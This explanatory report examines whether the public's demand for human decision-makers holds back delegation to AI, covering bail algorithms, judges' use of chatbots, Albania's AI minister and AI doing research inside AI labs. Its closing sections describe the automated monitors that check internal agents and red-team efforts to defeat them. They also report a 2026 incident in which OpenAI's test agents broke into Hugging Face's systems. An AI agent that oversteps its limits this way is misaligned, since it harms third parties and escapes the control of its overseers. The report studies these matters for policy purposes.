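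In Dane County, the judge improved on the algorithm's recommendations, whereas most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made them worse. These results don't contradict each other. The PSA recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, which reflects the county's chosen tolerance for risk as well as the predictions, and a formula with a different tolerance might have done better. The trial also followed only one judge, who may have been unusually good. Both studies found that the judges were really making the decisions.

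Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly conclude from the literature as a whole that the scores have had at most modest effects and that there is little sign judges rely on them too much. They add that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

Several features of the job probably explain why judges don't simply defer to software, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did. A judge has no manager comparing her speed with the software's, the law expects her to give reasons in public, and lawyers in the case will notice her mistakes. Most reviewers at private companies have none of these protections. Judges may also find it easy to resist a tool that sorts people correctly only two times in three, and they might defer to one that was nearly always right.

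### What happens after the hundredth score

The fading in Kentucky and Virginia shows that judges' responses change with experience, and most experiments aren't designed to detect that. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change as they use the tool.

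The two statisticians split the tool's effect into parts. The *immediate effect* is what happens when someone first uses the tool. The *habituation effect* is how much that changes after long use. Their sum is the *global effect*, the difference between always having the tool and never having it. The *skilling effect* is what happens when someone used to the tool loses it.

For example, suppose a judge decides 70% of cases correctly without a tool and 75% when she first uses one. After a year she relies on it too much and gets 71% right with it, and only 66% without it because she is out of practice. The immediate effect is +5 points, the habituation effect is −4, the global effect is +1 and the skilling effect is −4. If researchers showed her the tool in a random half of that year's cases, they would compare 71% with 66% and report a gain of 5 points, although adopting the tool had raised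 her accuracy by only 1. If she had instead learned from the tool and made better decisions without it, they would underestimate the gain.

The Dane County trial randomised cases in this way, and its researchers tested whether seeing the PSA in some cases affected the judge's decisions in later ones. They found no evidence that it did but acknowledged, as Wang and Baiocchi point out, that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design with many decision-makers, in which some always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. They offer no new data on judges, and their method assumes that the tool doesn't change during the trial, which would rule out many current AI products. Still, the decision-makers who lose the tool would show directly whether people can do the job without it, as a human checkpoint must when the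 machine fails.

### Who gets the blame

Albright's judges seem to have believed that following a recommendation would protect them from blame. Legal scholars have worried that judges would think this way, since a judge who releases a high-scoring defendant is easy to attack if the defendant reoffends. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public assigns blame this way.

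In one study, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another crash. In different versions, the judge decided alone or received advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, which she either followed or rejected. Respondents blamed the judge slightly more when she had followed the algorithm's advice than when she had decided alone, by 9 points on a 100-point scale. They also blamed her about 6 points more when she had rejected its advice to imprison him. The two increases were statistically indistinguishable, and the probation officer's advice affected blame at least as much as the algorithm's.

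The effects were small, and in a second study of 1,423 people they were no longer statistically significant. Still, following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. This may be because people want judges to decide for themselves. In the second study, those who blamed the judge for following the algorithm tended to think she should have relied more on her own judgement, and a common theme in their comments was that judges "hold the office" and so must make the decision themselves.

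This is some of the better evidence that people want more than a nominal human decision-maker. All the respondents knew that a judge had made the decision, but some rated her lower because they thought the algorithm had made it in practice. However, they were judging her after a death, when any decision to release the defendant looked bad. The study didn't cover people jailed unnecessarily, whom the public rarely hears about, and the statistical method used to link the blame to that belief leaves room for other explanations.

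If Ozer and colleagues are right about the public, Albright's judges may have misread public opinion, or they may have had a different audience in mind. The average respondent in this experiment was no less likely to vote for the judge, but a judge facing re-election also worries about an opponent's advert and a newspaper's front page. Judges respond to the consequences they expect, so a recommendation can influence them even if it would not actually protect them from blame.

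### Would people accept a machine as the judge?

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, examined replacing the human judge entirely with an AI. Americans rated the fairness of legal proceedings that differed in whether a human or an AI presided, whether the person affected got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. On average, they rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised the AI's ratings, and an AI that offered both could be rated as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

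That result resembles Henning and Langenbach's finding that individual reasons in an official letter mostly made up for the absence of a human. The comparison favors the AI, because a human judge can also hold a hearing and explain her decision, which restores her lead. Surprisingly, that lead came mostly from doubts about whether the AI would be accurate and consider the case thoroughly, and less from a feeling that the litigant had no voice or that the AI didn't understand her. A better AI could address the first kind of doubt, which many of Bansak and Paulson's respondents also seemed to have about bail decisions.

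### Generative AI in chambers

A risk score gives a judge one number to weigh, while a chatbot can summarise the evidence, research the law and draft the ruling, which are the steps by which she would normally form her own view. In a UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff in 96 countries, published in 2024, 44% of respondents had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for their work, but only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. The respondents weren't a representative sample.

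AI guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in 2023, makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 that judges may use AI but may not let it replace their reasoning, after a judge quoted ChatGPT's answers in a decision about an autistic child's medical costs. Interim guidance issued in July 2025 advised American federal judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. California required courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on it by December 2025.

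These rules repeat the condition in *Loomis* that the judge must be the one who decides, and compliance is just as hard to check. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew orders that contained serious errors, including made-up quotations. They told a senator that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Lawyers in the cases had spotted the mistakes. A patient who gets a denial letter has no lawyer checking it, but even lawyers can only catch errors visible in the text, so they would not catch a well-written draft that the judge had barely read.

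Researchers could study judges' use of AI drafts the way they studied risk scores, for example by providing drafts in some cases and not in others. The outcomes would be harder to evaluate, because no event like a missed court date would show that a legal ruling was wrong.

Letting software decide cases outright goes further than giving judges risk scores. The best-known example is Estonia's "robot judge" for small claims, which was widely reported in 2019, but the country's justice ministry later denied the reports. China has put AI into many of its courts, but its highest court said in 2022 that AI may only assist judges and may not decide cases. In private arbitration, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes argued on paper. It drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it takes effect, in the same way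 that a claims doctor signs off on a claim.

For decades, Germany has gone further than any of these, in a procedure that attracts little attention. A creditor can apply for an order to pay, and a court's computer system issues it after checking that the form is in order. Nobody checks whether the debt exists. The debtor has two weeks to object, after which the claim can go to an ordinary case before a judge. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can go on to get an order that bailiffs will enforce. Any debtor can get a human judge by objecting, but only if they open the letter, understand it and reply in time.

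## Political leaders who consult or appoint AI

If the demand for human decision-makers can hold back AI anywhere, it ought to do so at the top of government. A prime minister who uses AI risks headlines, questions in parliament and lost votes, whereas a German debtor who receives a computer's payment order deals with it in private.

Some politicians have consulted chatbots, two governments have given an AI system an official position, and a few candidates have run for office promising to let an AI decide for them.

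### The Swedish prime minister's second opinion

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told a business newspaper that he often used AI tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. For example, he asked them what others had done, or whether he should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT", which became the title of UNN's report. Kristersson's spokesperson replied that the prime minister didn't give the tools sensitive information.

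That reply dealt with secrecy, but Dignum was also complaining about influence. A better reply would have been that nobody votes for a prime minister's human advisers either. However, journalists can find out who those advisers are, and a prime minister can dismiss one for bad advice. A chatbot's answers depend on choices made by a private company, and many other politicians may be getting similar answers.

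By his own account, Kristersson was still making the decisions. A second opinion normally comes after a first one, and that order was safer in the Spanish experiment on simulated criminal cases. Only Kristersson knows whether he formed his own view first.

The office of Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, didn't promise that he would stop consulting chatbots. The public knew about the habit only because he had mentioned it. In Britain, New Scientist needed a freedom of information request to get the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked the chatbot which podcasts he should appear on. A leader who watched the Swedish row could reasonably decide to keep using a chatbot and stop talking about it.

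### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government advertised its use of AI. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the state's online services portal. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister for artificial intelligence and promised that it would make public tenders "100% free of corruption". Rama argued that Diella had no personal interests and no cousins (Arab News, *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*, 2025).

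This argument reverses the usual demand for a human decider, because someone who expects officials to steer contracts to their relatives may find a machine more legitimate than a person. But people still build and run the machine. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The agency's director was charged and placed under house arrest, and the authorities froze more than €40 million in assets. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) adds that there is no indication so far that anyone used Diella itself for the alleged fraud.

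The Albanian account of Diella's planned role in procurement has narrowed since the appointment. The table draws on a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), DESIblitz, ABC Color and Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*.

| When | Whose account | Diella's role in procurement |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Rama's government | Manage and award all public tenders |
| After the appointment | Enio Kaso, AKSHI's head of AI | Advise at four stages, with a human expert signing off at each |
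| September 2026 | Reida Kashta, head of the procurement agency | Still in development, with the technical specifications barely finished |
| November 2026 | Rama | Manage a virtual file on each business, while AI analyses risk and prepares documents |

Diella could have a lot of influence even under Kaso's modest-sounding version. Three of his four stages come before anyone bids: drafting the terms of reference, setting the eligibility criteria and fixing the price ceiling. An official can rig a tender by writing criteria that only one company meets, and software that drafts the criteria could favour a company in the same way, by accident or because someone had tampered with it. The human experts would have to notice the bias in a document that looked normal.

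Meanwhile Diella went on working as a service assistant. In a video launching a new procurement system, the government said Diella had handled more than 3 million interactions and helped issue over 160,000 stamped documents, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Helping people obtain certificates isn't usually a minister's job. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that Diella was a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

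### Who answers for Diella

The opposition's objection was constitutional. The presidential decrees that created the government had made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. When he first presented Diella to parliament, he gave up his own speaking time for its video. In that video, the avatar complained that people had called it unconstitutional, as Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* describes. (The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the government used for the avatar, later sued for €1 million, according to DW.)

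Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request in October 2026 and published its reasons on November 9. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that the decrees concerned one person, Rama, and laid down no general rule, so it couldn't review them as it would a law. It also found that the MPs had no standing to claim that the president had taken someone else's powers, because they hadn't shown that he had taken any of theirs.

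The court then held that Diella was a platform with no legal personality, not a minister, and that the decrees hadn't made it a member of the cabinet. The government therefore kept Diella, whose appointment and operation remain in force, according to TV Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026).

Two judges dissented. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026).

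The majority did limit how public bodies use AI. AI can't create, extend, transfer or replace a power the law gives an official, who remains responsible for whatever she does with it. Institutions must also ensure human oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone further than the case required, so officials may later dispute how binding these limits are.

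The ruling has the same weakness as *Loomis*. A procurement official who signed every recommendation from Diella would be legally responsible for all of them, even without having examined any.

### What losing bidders can check

On November 17, 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on procurement, according to Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026). He also came close to admitting that public distrust had changed the design. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes him as saying that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process would not end on Diella's screen, and that anyone with concerns would be able to check it by hand.

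Rama expected that losing bidders would at first "check every single page", and that people would then come to accept that the winners deserved to win. He seems to think the demand for human checks will pass once the system has proved itself. He may be right, but a government that believes this has little reason to make the checks permanent.

Manual auditing also works more like an appeal than a human checkpoint, since nobody has to do it before an award takes effect. A losing company knows its industry and may have more incentive than a salaried reviewer to find mistakes. But it can use these advantages only if it sees the winning bid and the reasons for the award, and can get the award suspended before the winner starts work. Rama has not given up on the larger plan. That same month he said that the government was aiming for procurement done entirely through AI, according to 24 Ore's *Rama*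 (2026).

### An adviser to the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates gave its AI a more modest title but possibly a wider reach. According to the Dubai Media Office's June 2025 announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*, a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become, from January 2026, an advisory member of the cabinet, of the council that prepares its business, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse their decisions in real time. The government had already tried it out with the cabinet, according to Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government*.

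The UAE went ahead with the plan. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the adviser has been on federal boards since January and that the government aims to use AI agents in half of its sectors and operations within two years. In May the cabinet approved a first list of services to hand over to AI agents, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*.

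An advisory member can't outvote anyone, so the ministers formally keep all their authority. The government doesn't publish how often they depart from its advice, so outsiders can't tell. The UAE had no public row like those in Sweden and Albania, but this is weak evidence that Emiratis approve, since the country bans political parties and punishes criticism of the government. Legitimacy demand can slow delegation only where the government has to worry about it.

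### AI on the ballot

Voters have had a few chances to choose an AI directly. In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". ITV's *'AI Steve' stands as MP candidate for Brighton Pavilion* (2024) reported that the software would talk to constituents at any hour and help create policies, while Endacott would attend Parliament in person. He came last of eight candidates, with 179 of 52,363 valid votes (0.3%), behind the Monster Raving Loony Party, a long-running joke party, with 257, according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*.

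In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor that August and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Miller would sign the paperwork and attend the ceremonies as its "meat avatar". He received 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%, while the incumbent got 6,286, according to StateScoop. Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball* reports that OpenAI shut down Miller's account during the campaign. In 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, on a promise to let AI shape its policies. He came last of three candidates, with about 4,000 votes, roughly 9%.

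These results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI. Independents with novelty campaigns usually lose badly, and a voter who liked the idea might still have preferred to help decide which serious candidate won.

Before the votes, election officials also treated the person, rather than the AI, as the candidate. Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) states that no AI was running for office in the county, because only a qualified voter can be a candidate. Britain's election watchdog likewise clarified that the candidate was Endacott. Anyone who wants an AI in office must therefore persuade voters to elect a person who promises to obey it, and it would be hard for any law to enforce that promise. It would be similarly hard to legally prevent an ordinary politician from secretly following a chatbot's advice on every vote.

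Miller conceded but remained interested in the idea, and he announced a new organisation, the Rational Governance Alliance.

### What people tell researchers

In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich had 572 respondents read about EU decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. The respondents then rated three kinds of legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* is whether citizens can take part and make themselves heard, *throughput legitimacy* is whether the process is sound, and *output legitimacy* is whether the results are good.

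Respondents tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate. They rated politicians alone highest on input, but the study found no difference in ratings for process or results between politicians alone and politicians working with AI. The complaint that nobody voted for ChatGPT is about input, the only one of the three on which respondents thought adding AI made things worse.

That fits the Swedish case, where few critics claimed that ChatGPT had led Kristersson into a bad policy. But fewer than 200 people read about each arrangement, so the experiment could have missed small differences. It also didn't measure reactions to a real leader's use of AI, and party loyalty would presumably affect those. In *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024), Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues later found that British respondents wanted AI to carry considerably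 less weight than human decision-makers.

Polls can give a different impression. IE University in Madrid reported in 2019 that a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In its 2021 survey, 51% of Europeans supported reducing the number of national MPs and giving those seats to an algorithm.

The two questions differ too much to show a trend. The 2021 question combined two proposals, and someone who only wanted fewer MPs might have said yes to both. It probably measured contempt for politicians as much as confidence in AI. Still, a politician defending an AI minister could truthfully quote the result. Rama's remark about cousins appealed to the same contempt.

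### Whether the outcry changed anything

Consulting AI, the least visible of the three acts, drew criticism in Sweden but no commitment to stop. In Albania, the government's AI, Diella, still has its title despite an outcry, and a second system is on the way. Visibility should have helped opponents most there, because the government put Diella on a screen in parliament. The outcry didn't even end that display, which suited a prime minister who wanted attention for his reforms.

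Albania's government did reduce the power it planned to give the software, but public resistance was only part of the reason. The decrees made Rama responsible for Diella before the opposition went to court, and AKSHI described human sign-offs well before the ruling. Klan Kosova's *Qëndrimi për IA në OKB* reports that Rama told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, weeks before the court decided, that an algorithm holds no mandate. The technology was also unfinished, and since the government couldn't yet automate its tenders, it lost nothing by promising not to.

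Rama's promise of manual checks is the best evidence that distrust changed the plan, because he linked the checks to the distrust himself. But the system isn't running yet. The evidence will be better once Albania has used it to award contracts and a losing company has tried to overturn an award.

Consulting is harder to study because a leader can hide it. Researchers could request the chatbot records of ministers and their staff for the months before and after a row like Kristersson's. If use fell in the minister's office but rose among the aides who write the briefings, the criticism would have made the consulting less visible. The minister could then truthfully say that he never asks a chatbot, even though a chatbot had drafted advice he reads.

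## Decisions no public audience sees

Most decisions that people hand to software get far less attention than a prime minister's use of a chatbot. For the public to object to a decision, someone affected by it has to learn that it was made, know who or what made it, and have some way to act. Nick van Terheyden, the Cigna patient with the vitamin D test, got a bill and a signed letter of denial, and he could appeal. Many decisions leave people with much less information or far fewer ways to act, even when nobody is hiding anything.

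### Why nobody objects

Sometimes no particular person is affected enough to complain. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes. US regulators reported nearly five months later that a large trader had started a program to sell about $4 billion of futures contracts at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs then traded with it and with each other. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, but much of the remaining loss fell on investors whose brokers or funds happened to be selling. The cause stayed in dispute despite the regulators' full attention, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a different trader with contributing to the crash.

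Prices affect people more directly, but an online shop shows each customer only her own. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, had more than 400 volunteers look up the same groceries at the same time on Instacart, a delivery service. Some saw prices up to 23% higher than others did. Instacart said it had been running random tests, which it ended within weeks. Shoppers evidently cared about the price differences, but they needed an organised experiment to discover them.

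Social media has the same problem on a larger scale. EU law requires platforms to tell users why they removed or restricted a post, and to file the reason in a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), counted 353 million filings from eight platforms in the first 100 days, about 41 a second. Ordinary ranking doesn't produce a filing. If the feed shows a post to 200 people instead of 20,000, its author will probably assume that people didn't like it.

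A rejected job applicant knows the result, but not who or what decided it. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of executives in three countries in which more than 90% of those with recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants. In the same survey, 88% of executives agreed that qualified people get screened out because their CVs don't match the job description exactly. The rejection looks the same whether it came from a recruiter or a filter, so job seekers can't act on their strong preference for a human. One applicant to iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, found evidence of age filtering by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the later one. The US employment regulator alleged that the company's software had rejected more than 200 people because of their age, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

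Comparing two results can also mislead people, who see the gap but not its cause. In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination.

Even people who know that an agency has acted against them may be unable to challenge the decision that led to it. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to pick out childcare benefit claims for extra checks, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official reviewed the high-risk claims by hand without knowing why the model had flagged them. Parents could dispute a demand for repayment, but they could not dispute the flag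 because they did not know about it. The wider scandal, in which the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, brought down the government in January 2021.

### From the clerk to the designer

The Dutch official could have done little about the model even if she had understood it, because she handled one family at a time and somebody else had chosen nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) had already described this problem in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, which traced how power in large agencies moved from the officials who decide cases to the people who design the system.

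One of their examples is Dutch student grants. Officials once knew many applicants personally and had wide freedom in deciding. They sometimes gave girls less because girls could sew their own clothes, and one head of department refused students he saw arriving by car. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person looked at an application only if the student formally objected. By around 2000, students were entering the information themselves.

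Dutch traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system a camera photographed the number plate, a computer sent a fixed fine, and the prosecutor could no longer take a missing sign into account. Drivers could appeal, but few did. At first the collection agency didn't print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

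Much of this was an improvement. Grants no longer depended on what an individual official happened to notice, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research finding that decisions followed the law more closely when software fully supported them. They also note that most of the remaining errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too much. The middle stage, in which a human confirmed the computer's proposals, may therefore have been the worst of the three, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep a human at the end of an otherwise automated process.

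When an agency automates its decisions, the freedom to decide can move to the software's designers, who have to turn vague legal terms into exact ones. Suppose a grant agency's software counts gifts from grandparents as income, so 5,000 students lose their grants. A reviewer who spends an hour on each refusal will find that the software applied its definition correctly every time. She may have all the information, time and skill she needs to review any single file, but none of the files records the designers' decision to count the gifts as income.

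*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the US tax service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although the agency doesn't record race. The paper traced much of the gap to choices about what to look for when selecting returns, such as wrongly claimed tax credits rather than the total amount of unpaid tax. A conscientious auditor would find real errors in the returns she received and have no reason to suspect a problem with how they were selected.

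A challenge to a single decision can occasionally extend to the design of the system that made it. For example, an administrative court rejected the way Dutch student-finance software interpreted the rules on travel expenses. Such a ruling can help every student in the same position, but a student first has to suspect that the software's rule is wrong, and not just her own result.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules, and left open whether it applied to work such as teaching, nursing and policing. General-purpose AI is now reaching that work. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a police officer can use the same chatbot to draft an email, summarise a witness statement or sort referrals about vulnerable people. Each new use takes only a prompt, and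 much of the uptake comes from staff rather than a formal rollout. When staff adopt a use themselves, there may be no designer to question, because nobody wrote down how the summary should weigh one part of a statement against another.

### What the registers list

The public needs to see how a system is designed if the important choices are made there. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that agencies publish their decision trees and checklists, and that parliament review how a new rule would be turned into software before the rule took effect. Some governments have since created public registers of the algorithms their agencies use.

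The registers have been far from complete. A 2024 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit, *Focus on AI in central government*, found that 70 public organisations were using or testing 433 AI systems. About 5% of the systems appeared in the national register, which wasn't compulsory. Britain made its register mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but almost a year later it held 33 records, according to a 2025 report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

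Both counts are more than a year old, and the registers have grown since. A register can list only the systems an organisation knows it has, so it misses an officer's unreported use of a chatbot. Even a complete register would serve mainly journalists, researchers and campaigners, since few applicants will look up the software behind a refusal. The registers also cover only public bodies, whereas private companies set most prices and credit limits.

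### When AI does the work of building AI

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, which meets none of the four requirements for an audience. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

The figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI plays no part in a task at AL0 and works with no human involved at AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

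Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, drawing on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The index measures how much the AI does, not how well people supervise it. If supervisors read less of Claude's work, a task could move up the scale without Claude having improved. Supervision is under pressure, since The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits the company's output.

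In August, about 30,000 AI agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate system examined the agents' records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.

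Business Today reports that one or two records in every thousand were flagged. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, and a person saw only one in every one to two million of them by this route. People also see agents' work through ordinary supervision, and the low figure may only mean that the agents rarely do anything alarming. Like a low override rate, it can't show whether the monitor misses things. Deliberate tests can show this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

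Suppose an AI agent chooses which of two training methods to try, and its supervisor approves the choice in a few seconds. If the choice makes a later model slightly less reliable, the effect will be spread over millions of users. None of them will know there was a choice, and a user who gets a bad answer can't trace it to one decision among a billion. She can switch to a competitor, but she has no one to appeal to and no reason to think the competitor decides differently. The same is true of larger choices that people still make. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in one week of July, and no customer would have noticed if it had been 3%.

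The usual substitutes for a public audience are also weaker here. Several American states now require AI companies to publish their safety practices, but those publications don't reveal particular decisions, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. Released products aren't a reliable guide to those decisions either, because companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University.

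Outsiders can investigate if a company lets them in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. As quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

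Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where the redactions mattered. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what speeds up the research would damage the company commercially and help others go faster, worsening the risks METR is worried about. The argument is reasonable and would apply to any company in that position, because the evidence outsiders need to judge its decisions could also help its competitors.

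Companies can weigh disclosure against competitive risk differently. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published an internal measure of how well the company's models predict text, while acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. OpenAI chose to disclose the measure, which tracks progress but doesn't show who or what made the decisions behind it.

Expert readers matter even when the public isn't paying attention. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Hardly any customer would have noticed the survey's size, but METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

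It is also unclear whether the public would want a human to make these choices. The experiments on parole, loans and hiring covered decisions that judge a person, which choosing a training method does not involve. People might object for other reasons, such as fear of where the research leads, but that is different from a patient wanting a doctor to read her file.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows what happens when a laboratory's internal decision process suddenly gets an audience. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Path to Astra*, METR's list of its work, and Mint Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). Dates for the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection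 law, come from Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 28 | AI company employees publish an open letter on slowing automated AI development |
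| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |
| By September 11 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI |
| September 30 | METR's president submits testimony to the Senate; news emerges of an FTC inquiry into several AI companies |

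The full accounts came out 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. OpenAI had already announced its pause by then, so the pause can't have been a response to those accounts, though it may have been a response to earlier publicity. The Senate inquiry came afterwards. The FTC's inquiry is weaker evidence that disclosure works, because Axios reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

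The open letter urged Washington to back international work on controlling how fast companies automate AI research, and Mint Research cites a count of 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It came eight days after OpenAI's finding, but the incident may not have prompted it, because the letter was about the speed of AI research. The signatories were employees, who can see decisions that customers can't and can object or resign. That makes them the nearest thing these decisions have to an audience, though they depend on the companies for their pay.

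Within about eleven weeks, disclosure had led to letters, testimony and inquiries, which was fast compared with the Dutch benefits scandal, but not to a binding rule. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that President Trump had rejected the idea of new binding rules. The conditions for disclosure were also favourable, because the agents damaged another company, which noticed and said so three days after the attack ended. If the agents had done something similar entirely within OpenAI's own systems, only OpenAI could have reported it.

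### Objecting in advance

People can sometimes prevent a decision from being delegated to a machine. Californians voted down a law replacing cash bail with algorithmic assessments before it took effect, and airlines can't remove a pilot from the cockpit until regulators change the rule that requires two. Both changes needed approval, so they became public while they were still proposals.

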